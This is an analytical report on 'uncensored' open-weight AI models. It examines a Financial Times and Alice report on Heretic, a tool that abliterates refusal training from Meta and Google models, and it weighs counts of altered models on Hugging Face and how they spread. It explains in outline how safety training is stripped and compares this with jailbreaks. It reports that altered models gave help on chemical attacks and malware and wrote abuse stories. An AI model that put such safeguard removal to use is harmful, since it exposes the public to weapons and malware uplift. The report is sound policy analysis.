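# Uncensored versions of open AI models: the Financial Times and Alice report of May 2026 and the evidence around it

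## What the Financial Times and Alice reported

On May 25, 2026, the Financial Times reported that free software can strip the safety training out of AI models that Meta, Google and other companies publish for download, and that people had used such software to make thousands of altered versions. The newspaper worked with Alice, a company that tests AI models and sells protections for them. An uncensored model is a downloadable model that someone has altered so that it seldom or never refuses a request. It will usually try to help with a weapon or a piece of malicious software, for example, when the standard version would decline.

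The full article is available in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. It combines tests with figures from a single programmer, and these two kinds of evidence deserve different degrees of trust.

In its own test, the FT ran Heretic, a free program released in late 2025, on Meta's Llama 3.3. The program removed the model's refusals in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the toxicity of a poison. In tests by the FT and Alice, altered models also gave responses on biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. One of these models, a version of Google's Gemma 3, answered a request about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

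These results are demonstrations rather than measurements. The article doesn't give the number of prompts, the compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing) or an expert's opinion on whether the answers were correct. It also omits the size of the Llama model and the make of the computer. Both matter for the ten-minute figure, since larger models take longer. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that counters terrorist activity online, spoke of "a matter of minutes" only for smaller models, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

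An answer to the poison question shows that the model no longer refuses, but it doesn't prove uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could find without the model, because toxicity figures for well-known poisons also appear in reference works. The abuse stories are harmful in themselves, whether or not they are accurate. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) had also given evidence that the refusals disappear, describing an Alice test in April in which six altered models answered 96 to 100% of harmful requests.

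Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, gave the FT its figures for scale. He said that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models, that users had downloaded these 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, a newer Google model, within 90 minutes of its release. The article reports no independent check of these claims and gives no other figure to support its opening reference to thousands of altered versions.

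The count of 3,500 probably overstates the number of separate alterations. Three months after Heretic's first release, Weidmann's post *Heretic 1.2 released* put the total at more than 1,300 and said that this included compressed copies. Repackaged copies like these contain the same altered model as the original upload, compressed or converted by someone else, often to fit on a smaller machine. If Weidmann counted the same way in May, there are fewer than 3,500 distinct models. His total is still well within the 6,000 or more altered models of this type that WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report of May 31, found on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

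The figure of 13 million likewise counts downloads, not people, and the number of people could be far smaller. Hugging Face does not publish counts per user, as Sokhansanj (2025) explains in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of more than 8,000 modified models. Someone who runs a model on a rented computer may download it again each time the machine starts.

The Gemma 4 claim is the easiest of the three to believe. It concerns one expert who was already prepared, and others have seen similar speed. CBS News reported that Tech Against Terrorism found builds advertised as an altered version of an Alibaba model within a day of that model's release.

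### Weights and refusals

A modern language model consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights, whose values are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines weights as the parameters a model uses to turn an input into an output. For practical purposes, anyone who has the file of weights has the model.

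The maker of a closed model, such as Anthropic with Claude, keeps that file on computers it controls and lets people send requests over the internet, so it can watch for misuse and act on it. To illustrate the contrast with open-weight models, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites accounts that Anthropic banned and reported in 2026 after they had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The maker of an open-weight model publishes the file, as Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all done. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared such a model to a helper "you just get to take home" in an interview with CBS News. Anyone can download the model, study it, change it and run it offline on a private machine, where the developer can't see how it is used.

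The FT called these models open-source, as many people do. Strictly, open source refers to published program code, and a company can release a model's weights without its code. Removing a model's refusals depends on having the weights.

A developer can withdraw or change a closed model overnight, but can't recall copies of published weights that people have saved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and the FT gave a similar range of six to twelve months. This gap matters because removing refusals adds no ability. An uncensored model can do roughly what its original could, so the risk rises as the originals improve.

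A model learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training. In the first and longest stage, it learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing and picks up facts and skills, including some that its developer would prefer it not to share. A later stage, post-training, shapes how it behaves. Sokhansanj describes two widely used methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the developer uses their judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as those people would. The developer then adjusts the main model's weights so that it produces higher-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the recorded preferences. With either method, if the judges prefer a polite refusal to a working answer whenever a request is harmful, the model learns to refuse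 such requests.

This training gives the model only a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Some still get through, and users complain that chatbots also refuse innocent ones, as WXXI News noted. Developers of closed models therefore add further safeguards around the model. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described this strategy as defence-in-depth, which combines protections in training, more at the point of use, and monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does not leave the system unprotected.

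A downloaded model lacks most of those layers. The filters that screen requests and the staff who review suspicious accounts are part of the developer's service, and someone who runs the model at home can do without them. Only the trained refusals come with the file. Someone who has the weights can remove those too, because the model's refusals are separate enough from its knowledge that most of its knowledge remains.

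### How an altered model differs from a jailbreak

Long before Heretic, people were getting round refusals, mostly by jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks an intact model into answering, usually by disguising the nature of the request. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user meets the same refusals, and a developer who learns of the trick can try to block it on its own service. In an uncensored model, the weights themselves have been changed, which affects every conversation, and anyone who downloads the model can use it without special skill. Sokhansanj treats the two as separate problems because a jailbreak takes expertise to devise and a provider may patch it, while people can freely copy and share an altered model.

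In 2026, the security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. By manipulating the instructions that govern the model's behavior, Mindgard obtained dangerous material on several subjects, then got the model to set up a second, less restricted assistant. Mindgard called the method simple, but CBS News reported that the whole process took a week. The FT, by contrast, needed ten minutes to obtain a model that required no further manipulation.

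Closed models can also be jailbroken. In tests cited in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Closed models can sometimes be permanently altered too. Some developers let customers give a closed model extra training through the company's own service, and Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a model's protections, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The developer still held the weights and ran the service, so it could block this method, whereas Meta can do nothing comparable about a copy of Llama on somebody's laptop. The FT's wording, that the technique "cannot easily" reach proprietary systems, was about right.

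### From retraining to a free program

The makers of the earliest uncensored models, from 2023, used retraining. They gathered example conversations, removed those in which an assistant refused or moralized, and trained a model on the rest. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes one such model, whose makers combined training data stripped of safety material with a base model that had no moderation of its own. In such a case there was little to remove, because the makers had built the assistant without training it to refuse.

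Academic researchers soon showed that retraining also worked against models with thorough safety training. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 in computing. Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intended it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* concludes from these and similar experiments that safety behavior of this kind is shallow, and cheap to reverse for anyone who has the weights. The experiments support that conclusion well for the models of 2023 and 2024. However, specialists ran them, and retraining still required suitable data and some knowledge of how to train a model.

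Abliteration, which dates from 2024, made it possible to stop a model from refusing without retraining it, by editing its weights directly. The name combines "ablation", the removal of a part, with "obliteration". The method grew out of research into how models represent refusal internally. By May 2026, abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those uncensored by all other methods, according to research cited by WXXI News from NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

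Abliteration was already more than a year old when Heretic automated it in late 2025, but until then doing it well had taken a specialist. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told WXXI News that it had once been a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI laboratory, and that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could now do it. Schwartz has a product to sell, and a laptop at that price will handle only small models. But Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, made the same point more cautiously. He told the FT that stripping out safety features used to take "a more informed and persistent actor" and has become much easier for the average person. Interest in Heretic climbed steeply from February 2026 on GitHub, the code-sharing site where Weidmann publishes the program. By the middle of April some 17,800 users had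 bookmarked it, by Orr's count.

Most people who want an uncensored model do not need to run Heretic, because they can download one that someone else has made. In September 2026 a start-up began selling access to altered open-weight models through a web browser, according to SC Media, which cited TechCrunch. Its customers do not need a capable computer. The company presents the service as a tool for security teams that need to imitate attackers. Customers can set their own limits through a moderation layer, but the company had not yet put robust identity checks in place.

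### Weidmann and Alice

The two main sources for the FT's article have opposite aims, but both have reason to present uncensored models as numerous and easy to make.

Weidmann considers removing refusals good in itself. He told WXXI News that an AI model is an information tool much like a search engine, so criminals will use it as they use other tools. He also argued that a very small group of companies decides what their models may discuss, which "creates a stifling intellectual climate", and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their position becomes permanent. The comparison with a search engine fails if uncensored models give substantial uplift, because a search engine does not work through a problem with its user. The argument about power could still hold in that case, since a person may accept some harm to prevent a few people or companies from controlling a technology.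 High download figures help Weidmann's cause either way, because they show demand and suggest that any attempt at suppression comes too late.

Alice's interest is commercial. Schwartz, Iftach Orr, Alon Porat and Eyal Dykan founded the company in 2018 as ActiveFence, to moderate content for social media platforms. It took on its first generative AI work in 2022, for the model developer Cohere, and in January 2026 it renamed itself after the Lewis Carroll character and shifted its focus to AI model security, according to The Next Web's *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*. At the time it had about 350 employees, most of them in Israel, and Calcalist's *ActiveFence rebrands as Alice, shifting focus to AI model security* listed Amazon, TikTok and Nvidia among its clients and partners.

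Alice sells adversarial testing, in which its staff attack a customer's model to find weaknesses, and guardrails, which screen the model's inputs and outputs. On August 25, a few months after the FT's article, the company announced a $140 million funding round. SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) described its customers as "frontier labs and large enterprises". Alice says it protects eight of the ten leading AI laboratories and is approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli-founded Alice raises $140M to stop AI from going rogue*.

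Alice sells safeguards, so it benefits from public alarm about models without them, though less directly than it may seem. Its guardrails protect businesses that want their AI systems to behave, and do nothing about a person who runs an uncensored model at home because it has no safeguards. Ynetnews also names Google among the companies Alice works with, so by August at the latest Alice had a commercial tie to one of the developers its findings had embarrassed. Alice's language deserves more skepticism than its results. Schwartz's line to the FT, "The genie is out of the bottle", is a slogan, but any competent tester can confirm with free software that abliteration removes refusals, and Google did not dispute it.

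Alice did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub before it shared its findings with the FT. Security researchers commonly warn a company before they publish a flaw, so that it has time to fix it. Mindgard did this when it told Moonshot about its jailbreak, and Tech Against Terrorism said it sent its findings to the companies in its October report and invited comment. Alice's decision not to give notice probably did little harm, because abliteration had been publicly known for about two years and companies cannot fix weights that people have already downloaded. But notice would have given Google and Meta a chance to examine the outputs and say whether the altered models' answers were accurate, which is the information the article most lacks.

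### The companies' replies

Google told the FT that "abliteration is a known technical challenge facing all open models". It added that its open models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch to help prevent such troubling examples. The first part of the reply concedes the FT's central finding and extends it to every competitor. The second part is harder to assess because Google did not specify what the evaluations measure. Testing what a model can do with its refusals switched off would be directly relevant, but counting how often the published model refuses would provide no information about the model once those refusals are gone.

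GitHub responded that its rules prohibit "content that directly supports unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns" but allow source code that people could use to develop malware or exploits, because it considers such code educational and, on balance, beneficial to the security community. This policy suits ordinary security research, where defenders study the same attack code that criminals use, but it fits Heretic awkwardly. Heretic contains no malware and doesn't attack anyone's computer. It edits a file that its user can already edit, and any harm comes later, from what someone asks the edited model. Heretic appears to be permitted under the policy as GitHub described it.

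Meta declined to comment. Days before the article appeared, the Heretic project announced that it had received a legal notice from a firm representing Meta. The only account of this is the project's own, relayed in Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. The project said it had removed all altered versions of Llama from the repositories it controls, and in the same statement questioned whether Meta's own conduct in developing Llama was legal. It also announced extra copies of its code on other sites and work on ways to keep its models available without depending on any single host. If the account is accurate, the notice led to the removal of some finished models, but the program and Meta's published weights remained available, and together they are enough to remake those models.

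A person close to Meta told the FT that the company assesses what its open models can do before releasing them, under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. If Meta judges that a version poses a "catastrophic" risk, it withholds that version unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce the danger. In October, when CBS News asked about an altered version of the older Llama 3.1, Meta pointed to its safety evaluations and to a use policy that forbids harmful or illegal uses. A use policy restrains only people who are willing to follow it. Assessment before release can do more, because the developer still controls the weights at that point, and a model that never learned how to do something dangerous cannot explain it even if its refusals are removed. OpenAI tried to limit what its GPT-OSS models learned by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, though Ethayarajh told the FT it was "not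 clear at all" that this makes a model safe.

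## How many uncensored models exist

Nobody keeps a register of uncensored models, so researchers search Hugging Face, which hosted over 2 million models in total by September 2025, and decide which results qualify. Published totals range from about 3,500 to more than 29,000. They differ partly because the number of models grew between mid-2025 and late 2026, the period the data cover, but more because researchers counted different things.

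The AI security company 10a Labs (2026) gives the most detailed count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. It identified 12,360 repositories (folders for sharing a model's files) published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, of which 3,471 held originals. The largest count, from Tech Against Terrorism, covers every repository that advertises a model as uncensored. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reported a much smaller count, which covers models that carried one of three tags in July 2026.

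| Data up to | Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 11,598 | Models without effective safeguards, copies included |
| September 9, 2025 | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | Repositories that match a keyword search, copies included |
| Early March 2026 | 10a Labs | 3,471 | Originals, by any method |
| Early March 2026 | 10a Labs | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merged models and harmful datasets |
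| Late May 2026 | Weidmann, in The Irish Times | Over 3,500 | Models made with Heretic |
| Late May 2026 | WXXI News | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models |
| July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic |
| Late September 2026 | Tech Against Terrorism, in CBS News | Over 29,000 | Repositories that advertise a model as uncensored or without safeguards |

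### Originals and copies

The count depends most on whether copies are included. Of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs identified, 8,164 held repackaged copies of altered models. Another 547 held merged models, which blend the weights of two or more models into one, and 178 held collections of harmful training data, which are not models. A headline figure from this search could therefore be about 12,000 with these three groups included or about 3,500 without them.

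The earlier studies' totals look much closer to this one's after the same adjustment. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Zilong Lin and three colleagues, counted 11,598 models, but 8,647 of them were compressed versions of others, which leaves 2,951. Sokhansanj did not separate originals from copies in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, but more than half of the repositories he counted used a file format designed for consumer hardware, the one most repackagers choose. Copies probably make up at least half of his total too.

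The number of originals is the better measure of how often people remove a model's refusals, while the number of copies matters more for how hard the models would be to take down. The count of originals may slightly overstate the variety of models, because 10a Labs counted repositories and did not check whether any two held identical weights.

### Which models qualify

Lin and colleagues defined an uncensored model broadly, as one that lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content. This includes models that nobody altered. The earliest 36 in their collection date from March 2022 and include GPT-J and GPT-Neo, open models whose developers never trained them to refuse. The most downloaded is the base version of Mistral 7B, with 19,975,745 downloads. A base model has had no post-training, and the French company Mistral published this one without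 any moderation mechanism.

The broad definition is reasonable for a study of what criminals can use, since these models will answer many harmful requests. But it is a poor guide to how many models people have stripped of safeguards, and an even worse guide to how often people download those models. Lin and colleagues give an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in all. Seven unaltered releases from Mistral and EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-J and GPT-Neo, account for roughly 73 million. Sokhansanj, who searched for models that people had modified, found only 43.1 million downloads two months later.

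One weakness of Sokhansanj's search for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was that its keywords included "roleplay" as well as obvious terms such as "uncensored". Many people build role-play models for fiction or games, so the label doesn't show that anyone removed a model's refusals. He cautiously described the collection as models whose makers had probably meant to weaken or remove their constraints.

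WXXI News reported a figure for abliterated models only, which rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026. WXXI, which also drew on research by the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, did not specify whether the 6,000 included copies. 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals across all methods by early March, which suggests that it did.

Weidmann's own figures imply a similar total. In his post of about February 2026, he wrote that the 1,300 or more Heretic models, including copies, made up over a third of all abliterated models ever published, which would put the total at no more than about 3,900. By late May his Heretic count had grown by about 2,200. Adding those would bring the total to about 6,100, almost exactly the figure WXXI News gave. The two totals may be so close because both come from Hugging Face's own listings, in which case neither confirms the other.

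### How researchers identify them

The surest way to find out whether a model refuses requests is to run it and send it some. Nobody can do this for every model on a site as large as Hugging Face, which had about 700,000 language models in June 2024. According to Lin and colleagues, installing a single model takes ten minutes or more, so installing them all one after another would take over 13 years. Researchers therefore rely mainly on metadata, meaning a model's name, tags and description and the list of models and datasets its maker used to build it.

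Sokhansanj used the simplest method, a program that searched names, tags and descriptions for the keywords, merged duplicate results and dropped models that do something other than generate text. He then tested 20 of the 8,608 and found that they complied with most unsafe requests. He chose them to cover the main model families and sizes, and favored large and recent models. The test therefore gives a fair idea of what an uncensored model does, but little evidence of how many of the other 8,588 belong in the count.

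10a Labs ran a broader search. It used 55 terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and added everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published, which produced 17,727 candidates. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify each one as an original, compressed copy, merged model, harmful dataset or false positive. False positives made up 30.3% of the candidates, which suggests that a plain keyword search brings in a lot of irrelevant material.

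GPT-5 assessed each candidate once, and no person checked the results. The company acknowledged this and that it had not measured precision (the share of the models it counted that qualified) or recall (the share of qualifying models that it counted). It reported exact figures, but nobody knows how large their error is.

Lin and colleagues compared several ways of identifying uncensored models on 2,436 models they had already labeled, half of them uncensored. Keyword matching was right for 74% of the models. Asking Llama 3.3 to classify each model from its metadata, which resembles what 10a Labs later did, was right for 85%. GPT-5 is considerably stronger than Llama 3.3 and probably makes fewer mistakes, but an error rate of several percent would not be surprising. A 5% error rate would mean about 170 mistakes among the 3,471 originals.

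Their own method did better by using the relationships between models. It mapped each model and training dataset as a point and joined two points with a line if one came from the other, for instance because someone had compressed a model or trained it further on a dataset. A neural network then learned from the labeled examples to judge each point by its own description and those of its neighbors. If a model's description doesn't mention safeguards but its maker lists a dataset full of harmful answers among its training material, a keyword search could miss the model, whereas the map exposes it by linking it to that dataset.

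On the labeled models, this method reached a precision and a recall of almost 99%. The score somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Lin and colleagues had taken the labels largely from tags and descriptions. It therefore measures how well the method reproduces what uploaders wrote about their models. To test whether the models behave as described, they ran 84 of the models identified as uncensored on 55 harmful prompts each, and concluded that all 84 were uncensored.

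The paper's introduction describes the 84 as a random sample. According to the fuller account of the method, the researchers picked 48 models at random, 12 for each way of making an uncensored model, then added the models those 48 were made from. Finding no errors in 48 random picks would normally mean an error rate below about 6%. This is good evidence that most of the 11,598 fit the study's broad definition, and it is much better than the evidence for any other count in the table.

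Tech Against Terrorism's figure of 29,000 is based on how uploaders advertise their models. Some advertisements may be false, and some models with no such label will answer anything. The figure can still be roughly reconciled with earlier data from 10a Labs, which found that uploads of uncensored models of all kinds, including copies, peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. At about 1,000 a month, 10a Labs' total would have reached roughly 19,000 by late September. If 30% of the 29,000 were false positives, as in 10a Labs' own search, about 20,000 would remain. This calculation is rough and the agreement may be luck, but it shows that the number of uncensored models need not have more than doubled in under seven months.

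The tag count that Stokel-Walker reported, by contrast, is too low. At that rate of uploading, 6,500 models in July could not have become 29,000 by the end of September. Tags are optional, and many uploaders put "uncensored" only in a model's name or description.

All of these studies are also limited to Hugging Face, so they leave out private collections, smaller sites and ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart. They also leave out models that disappeared before the search. One account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. A search after that would have found about 8% fewer models.

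### Output before and after Heretic

By 10a Labs' count, people uploaded about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it, nearly four times as many. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. Heretic's share was 54% in the first months of 2026.

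The timing strongly suggests that Heretic raised output, but how much is less certain. The figure of 89 is an average over nearly two years, so it doesn't show any growth during that period. In Lin and colleagues' data, which include copies, the number of new models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. If originals followed a similar path, more were uploaded in the months just before Heretic than the average suggests, and the jump was smaller. Deleted models also make the jump look larger than it was, since a model uploaded in 2024 has had more time to be deleted than one uploaded in February 2026.

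Other evidence suggests that output would not have climbed this far without Heretic. Sokhansanj found that growth in new uncensored models slowed in the summer of 2025, which he linked to a shortage of notable new models to alter. If 132 Heretic models were 55.5% of November's originals, people made only about 106 by other means that month, not far above the old average.

Over the whole period after the release, however, models not attributed to Heretic averaged about 155 a month, three quarters more than before. Some of these may also have been made with Heretic. In the full dataset, 21% of originals show no sign of how their makers altered them, and another 17% are recognizably abliterated but with no tool listed. But some people who used Heretic would have removed the refusals another way if it hadn't existed, so not every Heretic model adds to the total.

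Heretic also seems to have encouraged people to keep publishing models. 10a Labs found that Heretic's users published an average of 4.6 models each, against 2.1 for people who retrained models on data without refusals. Just under half of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75% of people who used retraining methods. Over the same months, the number of accounts that had published at least one original grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. 10a Labs credits Heretic with this growth too, but its averages don't fully support that. If Heretic accounted for about 820 originals by early March, as estimated below, then at 4.6 each it had about 180 users, fewer than half of the newcomers. Unless many Heretic models went unlabeled, most of the new accounts used something else.

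Sokhansanj noticed that jumps in the output of altered models tended to follow major open-weight releases. The models people choose to alter have also changed with the market. In 10a Labs' data, Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed between 43 and 51%. Across the whole period, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the altered models and Google's Gemma for about 10%, though the FT concentrated on Meta and Google in its article. 10a Labs attributes Qwen's position to its wide use and found no sign that people prefer Chinese models for this purpose.

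### Checking the figure of 3,500

No one has published an independent count of Heretic models for late May, the date of Weidmann's figure, but 10a Labs' averages allow an estimate:

- 338 originals a month × 4.5 months ≈ 1,520 originals after Heretic's release
- 1,520 × 54% ≈ 820 of them made with Heretic by early March 2026

This assumes that Heretic's share in early 2026 held for the whole period, and its similar share in November supports that assumption. It leaves a gap of almost 2,700 between early March and late May.

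Growth after March alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Heretic's users had published about 180 originals a month up to March, and at that pace the total in late May would have been about 1,300. To reach 3,500, they would have had to publish about 1,000 a month, more than five times as many as before and roughly the monthly rate of all uncensored uploads in early 2026, including copies. Unlabeled models do not explain the gap either. Even if Heretic had produced all 1,520 originals, its users would have had to add about 750 a month to reach 3,500.

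Counting copies easily closes the gap. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies for each original, so 1,300 originals would correspond to about 4,400 models in total, more than Weidmann claimed. That average is probably too high for Heretic, whose models were new and had had less time to be copied. Weidmann's February figure of 1,300 models is a better guide. By the same estimate, there were about 640 Heretic originals at the time, which implies roughly one copy for each original.

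If the ratio stayed the same, 3,500 models in May would mean about 1,750 originals, and Heretic's pace would have had to double after early March. That is believable, since Alice noted that the program had reached first place on GitHub's trending list by April. With 2.4 copies for each original, there would have been only about 1,000 originals in May, and the pace would have fallen by more than half as the program became popular.

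A reasonable estimate is therefore between 1,000 and 1,750 separate alterations by late May, more likely in the upper half of that range. Weidmann's figure appears accurate as a count of everything people had uploaded, but about two or three times too high as a count of new models made with Heretic for release. Neither number includes models that people altered with Heretic and kept private, as the FT's reporters may have done in their test.

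The total has continued to grow. In *To narzędzie automatycznie usuwa cenzurę z modeli AI*, a post from about August on the Polish link-sharing site Wykop, real_scoria wrote that more than 5,000 versions had been made with Heretic. The post gave no source, and the number may be the project's own.

### What a download count records

Weidmann's other large number, 13 million downloads, is harder to interpret. Hugging Face publishes each repository's downloads for the past month and for all time. A model normally stays on a computer after the first download, so a person who uses it daily for a year may add only one to the count, while someone who downloads it again on each newly rented computer may add hundreds.

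The same 13 million downloads could come from 13 million people who each downloaded one model, 2.6 million people who each tried five, or about 72,000 automated jobs that each downloaded a model again every day for six months. None of these is an estimate, and the truth is presumably a mixture.

Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers, none of whom appear in the figures. This was rare in October 2025. Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large service that gives access to models from many providers, and found one uncensored model among 529. The browser service that a start-up launched in September 2026 works this way, so downloads may become a poorer guide to the number of users. The figures also omit copies that people share privately or download from other sites, and Hugging Face gave no download figure for 837, or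 nearly a tenth, of the repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*.

The 13 million figure is plausible as a count of downloads. It works out to an average of about 3,700 for each of Weidmann's 3,500 models, while the repositories for which Sokhansanj had data averaged about 5,500. Heretic's models were at most six months old, so their average should be lower. Neither average describes a typical model, because a few popular ones account for most of the downloads. In Lin and colleagues' collection, the mean was over 15,000 downloads, but only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000.

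Uncensored models are still a small part of what people download. Thousands of modified models together accumulated 43.1 million downloads over several years, according to Sokhansanj. A single standard model, a mid-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, had 38.4 million.

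## How modified models are copied and distributed

An uncensored model usually reaches its users in several steps. A developer such as Alibaba publishes the weights. A volunteer removes the refusals and uploads the result, and another volunteer compresses it to fit on a home computer. The user then downloads the compressed copy or installs an application that downloads it automatically.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs calls the people who remove refusals from models producers and the people who repackage the results redistributors. It found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors on Hugging Face, and only 24% of the producers were also redistributors. It saw no sign that the two groups coordinate, and they don't need to, because redistributors take whatever producers have made public.

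### From the developer to a home computer

10a Labs found that 61% of producers published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of all originals. One of the busiest producers used Heretic to alter models from 72 families in 79 days.

An altered model is as large as the model it came from. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, too much for many home computers. Redistributors shrink it by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantization. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 4 gigabytes but usually performs slightly worse. Redistributors also often convert the model to GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the information needed to run them into one file. Small models are best suited to this process, and 41% of the repositories in the study hold models with between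 3 and 8 billion weights.

Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies of altered models that 10a Labs found. The largest account made 2,905 with a partly automated system. It also takes requests from the public, so users who can't find a small enough version of a model can ask for one. Another account, which made 936 copies, chose models by searching their descriptions for words associated with uncensoring.

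The remaining account converts models of every kind, and only 364 of its more than 26,000 models were uncensored. 10a Labs reports this share as 6%, but its own totals work out at 1.4%, so its figure of 80% for the largest account may also be unreliable. The true share matters because action against a general conversion service would also affect many people who want ordinary models.

Modified models often reach users through applications. Many of these rely on Ollama, a free program that runs models on the user's own computer and can install them from its online library with one command. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. About 110 applications, some of which may also mention Ollama or Hugging Face, refer to the messaging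 service Telegram, where people can use an uncensored model by chatting with a bot, without downloading anything.

A single family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's place in Ollama's library. The producer whose models redistributors copied most often accounts for only 109 applications. 10a Labs concludes that use depends more on how easy a model is to install than on how many models exist. The timing gives this some support, because growth in new applications began to speed up several months before Heretic came out. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025.

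Heretic therefore can't have started the rise, and Ollama may not have either. Programmers may have been building more AI applications of every kind in those months. Ollama may also have included the leading family because people already liked it, rather than making it popular by including it.

### Why copies outlast a removal

A repackaged copy is a complete model, so copies in other people's accounts continue to work if the producer or Hugging Face deletes the original. 10a Labs argues that removing originals does little to reduce supply, because each has an average of 2.4 copies.

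Popular models have far more copies than obscure ones, which makes them harder to remove. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9. Many originals presumably have no copies, and deleting one of those would remove the model from the site, though people who had already saved it would still have it.

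The account with 936 copies has disappeared, but 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed it. 10a Labs reports that copies of the models remain elsewhere, but does not say how many. This is plausible because the account had only repackaged other people's work, so the originals were unaffected and anyone could compress them again.

If the full version of a modified model disappears, it cannot be recovered from a compressed copy, because compression discards precision. This would inconvenience someone who wanted to develop the model further, but most home users would have chosen a compressed version anyway. As long as the developer's own weights remain available, someone can remove the refusals again.

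10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the chain because a change at three accounts would affect half of the copies, whereas producers are numerous and scattered. That is true of the supply on any given day, but the effect might not last, because compressing a model is routine work that other accounts could take over. Removing models one at a time achieves even less. Stokel-Walker reported that in 2026 Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks but that many others remained.

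### The end of Heretic's development

Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, published his last post on GitHub on November 28, 2026. Police found him dead at his home in Bhopal, India, the following evening, according to Free Press Journal's *German AI Researcher Found Dead In Locked Room At Bhopal Home*. He was 41. The police suspect suicide and are still investigating. In July he had announced that he expected to become "permanently unable to develop software", without explaining why.

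Heretic is still available after the death of its lead developer, Weidmann. Head Topics' *Investigan muerte de creador alemán de Heretic en Bhopal, India* reported that the latest version, 2.1.0, is on GitHub and Codeberg, another code-sharing site, under a free license. The license, AGPL-3.0, lets anyone copy, change and publish the program without permission from Weidmann's heirs or the project, provided they share their own source code on the same terms.

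People who already have an uncensored model will notice no difference, because the model runs without Heretic. Weidmann said users had downloaded models made with Heretic more than 100 million times from Hugging Face alone, according to Head Topics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*. In May he had given the FT a figure of 13 million.

The effect on future models is harder to predict. Developers sometimes change how their models are built, and a program that edits weights may need an update when they do. Heretic was also still improving; version 2.0, released in early November, added a new method of removing refusals. If nobody maintains the program, it will probably work on fewer and fewer new releases.

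Somebody will probably keep maintaining Heretic. Head Topics reported that more than 43,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it by the time of Weidmann's death, and maintaining it would take only a few capable programmers. Even if nobody did, production would continue. Heretic accounted for only about half of new originals in early 2026, so losing it entirely would have cut output by at most that much, and by less if some of its users had switched to other tools.

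### Which models people alter

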